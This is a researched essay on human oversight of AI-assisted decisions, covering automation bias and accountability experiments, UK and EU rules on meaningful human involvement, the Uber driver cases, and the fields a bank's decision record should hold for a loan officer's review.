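In these experiments the researchers decided how much help people received. When people can make that choice themselves, some seem to use AI to make selfish decisions easier. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. Participants with a more prosocial outlook were more likely to involve the AI, so selfish people choosing it doesn't fully explain the difference. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it, though they may have formed that opinion to justify their choice.

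Delegation can also make it easier to cheat. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes research published in *Nature*. According to Disabled World's figures, which cover 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, 95% of people were honest when they did a task themselves, but only 12–16% were when they set a goal for an AI and left the method to it. Setting a goal let them profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

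These participants gave an AI instructions, but a reviewer receives its recommendations. They also stood to gain from shifting responsibility, while a loan officer gains nothing directly when her bank turns away a sound applicant. She might still save time by accepting the AI's recommendation to decline, especially if the bank judges her on how many applications she completes. The studies show that people will use an AI as a moral excuse when it benefits them, but not how often reviewers do so.

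A deployer's instructions may also affect reviewers' sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who acted under orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. People who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves. If a bank tells its officers to follow the system unless they have a strong reason not to, both the officers and their managers may feel that the decisions belong to someone else.

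### Being recorded and having to explain

Employers might try to restore reviewers' sense of responsibility by making them accountable, so that reviewers expect to have to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a flight simulation in 2000. According to Kupfer and colleagues, participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

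Imposing accountability had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), found that it did not significantly change how pilots performed in simulated flights. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so the experiment may have added little. Regardless of what the experiment imposed, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them more careful, or it may be more common among careful pilots.

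To test accountability, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, and then to do the same for another job. The dashboard misjudged three applicants each time. One group received only basic instructions, and another also received a warning that the system could make errors. A third group learned instead that data protection law obliged them to check the dashboard, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

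Members of this third group agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, averaging 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.6 in the basic group. But the software's record of their clicks, time and page visits showed no significant increase in checking. In the first task they opened an average of 10.5 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the basic group and 15.2 in the group that received the warning. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the basic group runs from about four fewer pages to eight more.

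The warning increased checking on some measures, but neither instruction led to significantly better choices. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. In this experiment, people who said more strongly that they checked because they felt responsible had not checked significantly more. An investigator should therefore be careful with such a statement from a reviewer, though it may be an honest account of her motive.

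One explanation from Kupfer and colleagues is that accountability improves performance when people must answer for how they decide, but not when they must answer only for the outcome. If so, a bank that questions its officers only after complaints may do less to encourage careful work than one that asks them to explain a random sample of decisions, including those that turned out well.

The audience for the explanation may also matter. Wilkins's (2019) master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a 1999 review of accountability between people, which found that the benefits were usually greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves and did not know their audience. People who know what their audience wants to hear can simply say it. If loan officers believe their manager prefers acceptances, having to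 explain themselves could make them accept more.

Wilkins asked 40 people to play a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The study comes close to testing the effect of logging, but it changed two things at once, because those who expected an interview also had no assurance that their play would go unrecorded.

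There is little evidence on accountability in work with automated systems. Wilkins found only two earlier experiments, including the one from 2000. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of a log, a signature or a required written reason. Faas and colleagues asked participants three open questions about their reasoning after every decision, but they asked all four groups, so the effect of the questions is unknown. Participants with only one action felt less responsible even though they had to answer the questions. A bank could test the effect of written reasons by requiring them from a randomly chosen half of its officers and comparing the catch rates of the two halves.

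## What the law counts as human involvement

If the loan officer rubber-stamps a recommendation to decline, data protection law may treat the decision as made by the software alone. A decision counts as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must give that person extra safeguards. EU law may forbid the organisation from deciding that way.

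These duties fall on the bank, which controls the use of the applicant's data, not on the officer. The bank therefore has a reason to insist that she really made the decision, because the rules on automated decisions don't apply if she did. That claim also makes the wrong decline look like her fault. An investigator should compare what the bank tells the regulator about its officers' role with what it tells the officers about how closely to follow the system.

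### The UK test

The UK kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after Brexit as the UK GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The old rules prohibited such decisions when they had significant effects, with some exceptions. Organisations may now make them more freely, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Data Protection Act 2018 now uses the same definition for law enforcement bodies, but its restrictions cover only decisions with significant adverse effects.

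Neither law defines "meaningful". Most of the detail comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. It also lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

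- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand how the system works, what its outputs mean and where it can fail
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every person they decide about. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. A person must also be involved before the decision takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person reviews a decision only if the customer challenges it. Those decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

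Job descriptions and training records can show an auditor whether the loan officer had the authority and the training, and the answer will be the same for all 200 applications she handles in a day. The auditor would have to examine this decision separately to learn whether she assessed the application and considered the repayment letter. The law could therefore count some of her decisions on a given day as solely automated and others not. The criteria set no minimum time, so 2 minutes and 24 seconds per application is not a breach in itself, but the bank would have to explain how anyone could weigh a file that quickly.

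The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. The draft uses "should" for this and for the five criteria, but "must" for the timing. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the regulator uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. The draft therefore doesn't present the record as a legal duty in its own right, though a bank without one would struggle to show that its officer was involved.

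The guidance was still not final in mid-November 2026. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, gave 29 May as the end of the consultation. In July the ICO listed the final version as due in "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming".

A statutory code of practice is also planned, and the regulator will take it into account when enforcing the law. In *Automated decision making* (2026), Burges Salmon, another law firm, expected the code before the end of the year, but Rijo reports that the ICO was still collecting evidence for it in October. The Act's definition already binds organisations, but the five criteria are the regulator's interpretation of it, which the regulator may revise and a court may reject.

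### Employers who thought their managers decided

The ICO published a report on recruitment on the same day as the draft guidance. The ICO had worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy. Many used tools that score candidates on written applications or skills tests. Most of the employers believed these tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose who went forward.

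The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, describes frequent signs that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. They rubber-stamped those scores or, in some cases, did not intervene at all. The ICO concluded that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

In a case study from the same chapter, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open everyone's answers and is trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated because she does not assess those candidates, even though she has the power to decide otherwise and a log would show every rejection as hers.

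Within one recruitment round, the successful candidate may therefore get a human decision while a rejected candidate gets an automated one. Like a bank that declines applicants, the employer is also unlikely to find out when it has wrongly rejected someone.

The findings don't show how common this problem is, because the ICO does not say how many employers had it and the employers took part voluntarily. Evidence that managers were "unlikely to review" low scorers also doesn't prove that they never did.

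Even so, the findings are a reason to distrust what organisations report about their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment infers that this figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study also believed their managers were involved, and the ICO often found that this involvement was not meaningful, so the true share of businesses making solely automated decisions could be well above 1%.

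The problem could be large in finance. The same assessment cites Bank of England figures for 2024 showing that 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The Bank's category must be broader than the legal one, because it includes systems in which people take part. The legal status of those systems depends on what the people do.

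The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. A rejected candidate may be better off with the second option than with a manager's cursory review, because she would learn that software had rejected her and could ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

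### Article 22 and the reviewer who defers

The EU still has the older, stricter rule. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Regulators and courts have read a requirement similar to "meaningful human involvement" into the article, though it doesn't contain that phrase. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

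The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, calls human oversight meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). The EDPS adds that if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one.

Suppose the loan officer read the repayment letter, assumed the system had good reasons, and signed the decline. She considered the evidence and had the authority to change the outcome, so she seems to meet the ICO's criteria, but by the EDPS's reasoning the decision was in effect automated. The EDPS paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a bank could not be fined for failing the paper's test. But it identifies a kind of deference that the ICO's criteria could miss.

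The EDPS's definition of "meaningful" is harder to defend because it depends on results. Participants in the first block of the heart-sound trial clearly exercised judgement, and it made their results worse than if they had accepted every recommendation. Under the EDPS's definition their involvement was not meaningful, although nobody would call their diagnoses automated. The ICO's approach works better for deciding whether a person made a decision, since people can make a decision and get it wrong.

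The EDPS also recommends a presumption of automation. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it operated on its own and organise oversight accordingly. One of its examples is HART, a tool that Durham police in England began using in 2017 to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but often followed the tool. Frequent agreement is a good reason to check for deference, though it doesn't prove it.

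Formal authority to override a system can also be weaker in practice than it appears. The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. A bank weakens the authority it claims to have given its officers if it disciplines them when an override goes wrong but never when an acceptance does.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

In three linked cases, drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola for information about the algorithms that managed their work. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the logic behind solely automated decisions, so the companies had an interest in showing that humans had been involved. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted the drivers' requests on 4 April 2023.

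Human review was disputed in the case on deactivated accounts, in which Uber had shut out drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that software had flagged the drivers and that at least one member of its risk team in Kraków had then investigated each case manually. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court held that Uber had not shown this investigation to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block.

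The lower court had accepted Uber's account. The appeal court overturned that decision and treated the deactivations as solely automated, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers' side. WageIndicator reports the opposite on whether the deactivations were solely automated. Fountain Court's version fits better with BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary. It reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused three of the four drivers information about automated decision-making, while the fourth had not sufficiently shown that the refusal was wrong.

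The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, so the court didn't need to find that the staff in Kraków had never opened a file. A company with records of what its reviewers examined, which drivers they spoke to and how often they cleared a driver would have had a much stronger case.

The other two rulings covered more routine uses of algorithms. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entries list a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and the allocation of trips for Ola, and the matching of drivers with passengers, pricing and average ratings for the second Uber case. The EU agency Eurofound's summary, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, adds that the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

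These cases were about access to information, but in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for the automated decisions themselves, as well as for telling drivers too little about them. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how complaints from 171 French drivers led to the fine. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

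Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and there is no final ruling. Because the authority considered the decisions fully automated, the fine is a poor guide to how it would treat a company whose reviewers looked briefly at each case.

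### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. These include systems for credit scoring, hiring and some medical uses, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain. The Act calls the developer the provider. Four of its articles matter most to someone investigating a reviewed decision:

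| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Record of the reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Names of verifiers, for remote biometric identification only |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | None required |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months | None required |
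| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support; keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months | No general requirement |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a recommendation. A provider can meet these requirements even if users never reverse a recommendation. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable people for oversight, but it doesn't require those people to record how they reached each decision.

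The logs in Articles 12, 19 and 26 record the system's operation. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified the match, but it has no such requirement for other uses, such as loans, hiring or insurance.

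The general logging duty in Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. A lawyer could argue that these include overrides, since a run of them is a good sign that a system is failing. A credit system would then have to log that an officer overrode it, but not her name, what she had read or why she disagreed. The legislators expressly required names for biometric matches, so they seem to have deliberately left that requirement out for other systems.

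A bank could therefore comply with the Act's logging rules and still have no record of its officer's reasoning. *ComplianceAtlas* includes an operator identifier in its list of log fields, which Article 12 does not require for credit decisions. The better legal reason to record what the officer did is that the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate their compliance, and Uber lost its case in Amsterdam because it could not do so adequately.

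The six-month minimum may also be too short for an investigation. If an applicant complains in the seventh month, the bank may already have deleted the log of the decision, unless another law requires the bank to keep it. Banks must store these logs with the documentation they keep under financial services law, which can require them to keep the logs longer.

These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece from November, gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies. Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's new definition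 already apply.

### Checklists and tests of oversight

An auditor could use a checklist to assess whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues give some example items: someone has told the reviewer about the tendency to trust AI too much, the reviewer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and companies already use them for other compliance work. But a company can tick every box while its reviewers miss most of the system's errors. The list could also grow without end, because the reviewer's skills, working hours and shift lengths may all matter.

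The alternative is to test the reviewers. An auditor could have them oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A company could also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups of reviewers different forms of explanation. Such tests measure the outcome the law is meant to produce, but they are expensive and need people trained in experimental methods. A result from a hospital may not hold at a bank, or even at the same hospital after a software update or a change of staff.

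*How to Test for Compliance* is a position paper and reports no experiment, but evidence from reviewers' behaviour supports its doubts about checklists. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, telling people about their legal duty to check the dashboard did not significantly increase checking, although it would satisfy a checklist item on informing reviewers of their duties.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an empirical test where the checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. This would miss the most worrying cases. The checklist would give a clear answer for a bank with trained officers, a written policy and a working override button, so nobody would test whether the officers catch errors. Whom to test should depend more on the harm a wrong decision can do, and on signs such as very fast acceptances, than on gaps in the paperwork.

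Checking the five criteria in the ICO's draft requires both documents and tests that use known errors. Documents can show a reviewer's formal authority and training, and the tests measure how she usually performs, but neither can show whether she assessed a particular application. For a single disputed decision, an investigator needs evidence from that decision, such as which documents she opened and what she wrote.

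Testing also requires a standard, and the law does not set a minimum catch rate. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if the company justifies it only after an audit begins. A bank can make such after-the-fact justification harder by writing down, before the first test, which result would make it change the officers' workload or stop using the system.

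## What the decision record should contain

The decision record is everything stored about one reviewed decision. It should include what the reviewer saw, did and wrote, such as the documents a bank officer opened and the reasons she gave. The bank has to choose what to record before anyone complains, because some facts can be captured only while the reviewer is working.

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission website, Thokozile Phiri asked whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw and which version of the model was running. Another user, Royce Priem, replied that these facts differ in kind, because nobody can later reconstruct what the clinician saw, or whether stepping in could still have changed anything, unless software captured it at the time.

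Asking the reviewer later is a poor substitute for a record made at the time of the decision. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a record written after the event may be accurate, but that a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. American courts similarly judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and they distrust new reasons it supplies once someone has sued.

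### Ten fields

| Field | Question for the investigator | Can the bank recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and recommendation | What did the system advise, and from what data? | Partly, if someone keeps old versions and inputs |
| Screen | What could the reviewer see without searching? | No |
| First judgement | What did she think before she saw the recommendation? | No |
| Evidence opened | Which documents did she look at? | No |
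| Active review time | How long did she work on the case? | No; the gap since her previous decision gives only an upper limit |
| Final decision and edits | What did she decide, and what did she change? | The decision, yes; the edits, only if the original survives |
| Reasons | Why did she decide that way? | No; only her recollection |
| Queue length and time limit | How much time could she spare? | Mostly, from the day's timestamps and targets |
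| Authority to override | Could she have changed the result, and at what cost to herself? | Written rules, yes; unwritten pressure, no |
| Later outcome | Was the decision wrong? | It emerges only later, if at all |

All ten fields can mislead. A version number, for instance, suggests that the bank could run the case again and get the same answer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for large language models, points out that providers keep changing a model after release and deployers keep changing the documents and instructions they give it. The system a regulator inspects may therefore not be the one that runs the following week. *ComplianceAtlas* treats a log with no link to the system version as a gap, but the link is not enough if the data have changed. Once a credit agency corrects the applicant's debt, the same model may recommend approval, and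 the rerun would not show the original error. The bank should store the original recommendation and the inputs behind it.

To record what was on the officer's screen for this application, a bank can save an image of the page, or save the page's contents and layout so that the page can be redrawn. A picture from the training manual shows only how the screen normally looks. The flight recorder on Flight 447 similarly did not capture what the pilot's airspeed display showed. Even a saved page does not prove that the officer noticed a particular line.

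An officer may open a letter without reading it, and one who never opened it may have heard about the repayment from a colleague. Active review time, the time she spent scrolling, typing or clicking on the application, is also ambiguous. Twenty seconds may be enough for an obvious case, and someone who reads a long letter without touching the mouse may be recorded as idle. Staff who know about the timer can also scroll or click without reviewing the application. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes office workers who responded to attendance tracking by swiping in briefly and leaving, after which Amazon began to count only visits of at least two hours.

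A field that allows only "accepted" or "overridden" hides the responses in between. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists other options for air traffic controllers, including modifying the recommendation, asking someone else to verify it and escalating it. Similarly, the log should be able to show that a loan officer approved a smaller sum than the system recommended. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a software company's draft standard, proposes storing each human edit as a comparison of the original and edited versions, together with the reason for the change. It also distinguishes a reviewer who declines to decide from one who runs out of time.

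The record should also list the options the reviewer had. The UK Home Office used a tool to recommend whether people on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a campaign group's complaint, alleges that the tool never recommended ending the tracking and that its forms had no standard text for doing so. If that is right, a caseworker's acceptance shows which of the two trackers they preferred, but it is weak evidence that they thought tracking was justified.

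Queue length and time limits show what pressure the reviewer was under. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that build and test software, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking how many cases are waiting. A daily average can hide an hour when the queue was unusually long, so the bank should record the queue length at the moment the officer opened the application. An entry of "no time limit" is misleading if her manager expects 200 decisions a day.

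The record should give the override rule in force on the day of the decision, including any conditions, because an officer may have the right to override but need a countersignature each time. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. The record should also show whether an override could still have stopped the decline letter from going out.

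The outcome should go in a separate, dated entry so that nobody mistakes it for something the officer knew when making the decision. This entry will stay empty for most declined applicants, and an empty entry does not mean the decision was right.

### First judgement on every case or on a sample

A recorded first judgement shows whether the reviewer changed her answer after seeing the recommendation, though it is unsettled whether judging first makes reviewers more accurate. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before it displays theirs and the AI's side by side.

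The officer's first judgement misleads if it is not independent of the system. If her screen already shows the system's figure for the applicant's debts, she may decide to decline because of that figure. If the figure is wrong, her agreement with the recommendation would be the same error counted twice. She may also enter any answer that gets her to the next page, since she can change it a moment later.

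Recording a first judgement on every case takes time and invites careless answers. Sampling takes less time, but if the bank samples one case in ten at random, it will have no first judgement for about nine in ten disputed decisions. Officers will also know which cases are sampled, because the recommendation is missing when they open them, and they may take more care over those. The sample would then make their ordinary work look more independent of the AI than it is.

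Sampling is therefore reasonable for studying a team's habits but poor preparation for a dispute about one decision. When decisions are few and a wrong one could do serious harm, as with ending someone's benefits, the deployer should record a first judgement every time. A bank that handles 200 applications a day could require a first judgement for large loans and sample the rest.

### Why reasons for overrides alone favour acceptance

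Many organisations ask for a reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the system. One example is the Home Office's IPIC tool, which recommends immigration enforcement actions such as removal from the UK. According to Privacy International, which obtained the training materials through freedom of information requests, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Under some of the tool's rules, they also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

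In its own evaluation, the Home Office noted a higher acceptance rate than under earlier systems. That doesn't show that the form caused the rise, since the recommendations may have been better. The Home Office also told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations.

Theory still gives good reason to expect an effect. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who faces a penalty whenever she departs from a recommendation, and finds that the penalty makes her follow recommendations more often.

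A simple version fits the loan desk. Suppose the officer minds a wrong approval and a wrong decline equally, and call that cost *L*. Writing a reason for an override costs her effort *k*. If she puts the probability that the recommendation is wrong at *q*, accepting it has an expected cost of *qL*, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* + *k*. She does better by overriding only if

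*q* > ½ + *k*/(2*L*).

If a reviewer didn't have to give a reason for overriding, she would override whenever she thought the recommendation more likely wrong than right. If she must write a reason, and writing it bothers her a fifth as much as making a wrong decision, she will override only when she is more than 60% sure the recommendation is wrong. She will knowingly accept a recommendation that she considers 55% likely to be wrong. The less she cares about errors, the surer she has to be before she overrides.

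The extra writing can also discourage her from looking for errors at all. If she opens the letter and finds a mistake, which is the best outcome for the applicant, she has more to write.

If accepting a recommendation requires a reason that takes as much effort as the reason for overriding it, *k* applies to both choices and no longer favors acceptance. However, writing for 20 seconds on each of 200 applications would take 67 minutes a day and cut the time left for each application from 144 seconds to 124. Officers would probably save time by pasting the same sentence into every acceptance, which would make accepting less work than overriding again.

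In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. It separately asks them to log review decisions and the considerations behind the final decision. An organisation that follows only the first request will build a form that records reasons for overriding a recommendation but not for accepting one.

A workable compromise is to have the officer click on the document or figure that settled each decision, whether she accepts or overrides the recommendation. The bank can still require a sentence or two for overrides, because they may reveal a fault in the system, but it should then lower her daily target to allow for the writing time. It can also ask for a full explanation of a few randomly chosen acceptances.

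A decision record can capture a reviewer's reasons as fixed codes or free text. Fixed codes are quick to enter and easy to count, but they cover only the reasons their designers thought of. The Home Office's evaluation found that IPIC users chose the catch-all "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the list. Free text lets reviewers explain reasons nobody foresaw, but they may write nothing useful.

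A compulsory text box does not by itself produce an explanation. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms published under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to explain why they restrict content or accounts. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. Most of those 18 restated the rule or category, described the process or named no rule at all. One had the French word for "empty" in the required field for facts. The figure of 18 in 25 is rough because the sample took one statement per platform and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

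A code combined with a specific fact is better than either alone. "Affordability" could apply to thousands of applicants, but someone can check "affordability: loan of £6,000 still unpaid" against the file.

### Two records of the same decline

Suppose the bank had kept all ten fields for the officer's wrong decline. The full record might look like this beside the log entry it actually has:

| Field | Bare log | Full record |
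|---|---|---|
| Officer and time | Name; 15:51:35 | Name; opened at 15:50:00, decided at 15:51:35 |
| Model version and recommendation | – | Credit model 4.2; decline; inputs include an unpaid loan of £6,000 |
| Screen | – | Credit summary listing the loan; repayment letter one click away; no alert |
| First judgement | – | Approve, at 15:50:58 |
| Evidence opened | – | Credit summary; repayment letter for 12 seconds, before the first judgement |
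| Active review time | – | 95 seconds |
| Final decision and edits | Accepted | Decline; recommendation accepted unchanged |
| Reason | – | "System shows £6,000 loan still owed" |
| Queue and time limit | – | 50 applications left, including this one; 70 minutes until the end of the shift |
| Authority to override | – | Yes, with a second officer's countersignature |
| Later outcome | – | Complaint after 19 days; bank confirms that the loan was repaid before the application |

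An investigator can conclude from the bare log that someone using the officer's account accepted the recommendation at 15:51:35. The officer may have clicked without looking or trusted the system over the letter, or the letter may never have appeared on her screen.

The full record rules out the last possibility and makes the first unlikely. It shows that she opened the letter, decided to approve, saw the recommendation, and changed her answer 37 seconds later without reopening the letter. This looks more like the strong form of automation bias than rubber-stamping, because she had opened the letter and reached a different decision before she deferred.

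The bank's working conditions may also explain her decision. To finish her queue, she had 84 seconds per application, and she had used 58 when she saw the recommendation. To override it, she would also have had to find a colleague to countersign. The record cannot show which of these influenced her, or whether she understood the letter in 12 seconds. But it lets the investigator ask why she changed her mind at 15:51, which is much more useful than asking whether she was careful.

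The record also shows the error, because her stated reason contradicts a document she had opened. Brandes illustrates this with an invented clinical-trial record. The rule in that example applies only to changes made after a trial has begun, and the record lists a start date later than the change, so a reader who wasn't there can see that the decision was wrong.

Other entries would point elsewhere. With no first judgement, no document opened and four seconds of activity, rubber-stamping would be the likeliest explanation.

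### Empty reasons and reasons written by AI

Software can check that every field has an entry, but not that the entries mean anything. When Brandes tested an earlier record format of his own, it accepted a record with all 19 answer fields blank. Stricter checks catch blanks but not stock phrases. The format's own example records passed every check, although they gave the same instructions for challenging a decision in five unrelated lines of work. A program can find such repetition by comparing records, but a reader who sees only one may miss it.

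That comparison would fail if an AI wrote the reasons, because a language model can word each one differently and mention details from the file. If the system that recommended the decline also drafts the officer's explanation, an investigator would read the system's reasoning under the officer's name. The bank should label any AI draft and store it with the officer's changes, as CHAP does for edits to an AI agent's work. An unchanged draft doesn't show whether the officer thought about the decision, because she may have considered the draft and agreed with it or accepted it without thinking.

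### Watching the reviewer

A record this detailed is also a way of monitoring staff. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more thorough. But 23 of the 100 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and one described colleagues who "became depressed and less focused". The researchers recruited people with experience of software development, so the results may be a poor guide to how loan officers feel about having their clicks timed.

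People who feel watched may also try to look independent. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on how people behave when they care about the impression they make, with no money at stake. Participants in the treatment group followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others and scored 2.7 points lower. By the paper's estimate, they replaced advice they knew to be 85% accurate with answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time. A bank that praises officers for overriding AI recommendations may get overrides like these.

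An officer may also keep records defensively, opening every document for a second or writing "considered all evidence" on every application, because the entry will protect her if someone complains. This doesn't help the applicant and takes up time she could have spent on the file.

Records can also protect the employer at the reviewer's expense. If a bank stores a reviewer's clicks but not her queue, or her signature but not the rule on countersignatures, it has evidence about her conduct but not its own. A compulsory box stating that she has reviewed the whole file is worse, because she must tick it to continue and the bank can later use it against her. Such records can help create a moral crumple zone. A bank should not use a reviewer's timings or clicks in a disciplinary case unless it also produces the screen she saw, her queue and the rules she was working under.

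### Access and tampering

The officer should be able to see her own records and add a dated comment, but not change the original entries. An investigator needs the full record of a disputed decision. Line managers rarely do, and can usually plan workloads from team totals. The developer needs the inputs, the recommendation and the override reasons to find faults, but not the officer's name. The applicant needs the grounds for the decision and a way to challenge it, but not a log of how the officer used the software.

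These limits matter because organisations find new uses for records they already have. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, while only 18% considered reuse of the data a concern. A bank should decide in advance whether it may use review times to set targets or choose whom to dismiss, and should tell its officers what it has decided.

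The retention period is a compromise between the applicant's interests and the officer's. Privacy International complains that the Home Office keeps some IPIC data, including recommendations, for five years without explaining why. A bank that deletes its records after a few weeks will have none left when a complaint arrives. One solution is to keep the detailed activity data until the time limit for complaints has passed, then delete it unless a case is open.

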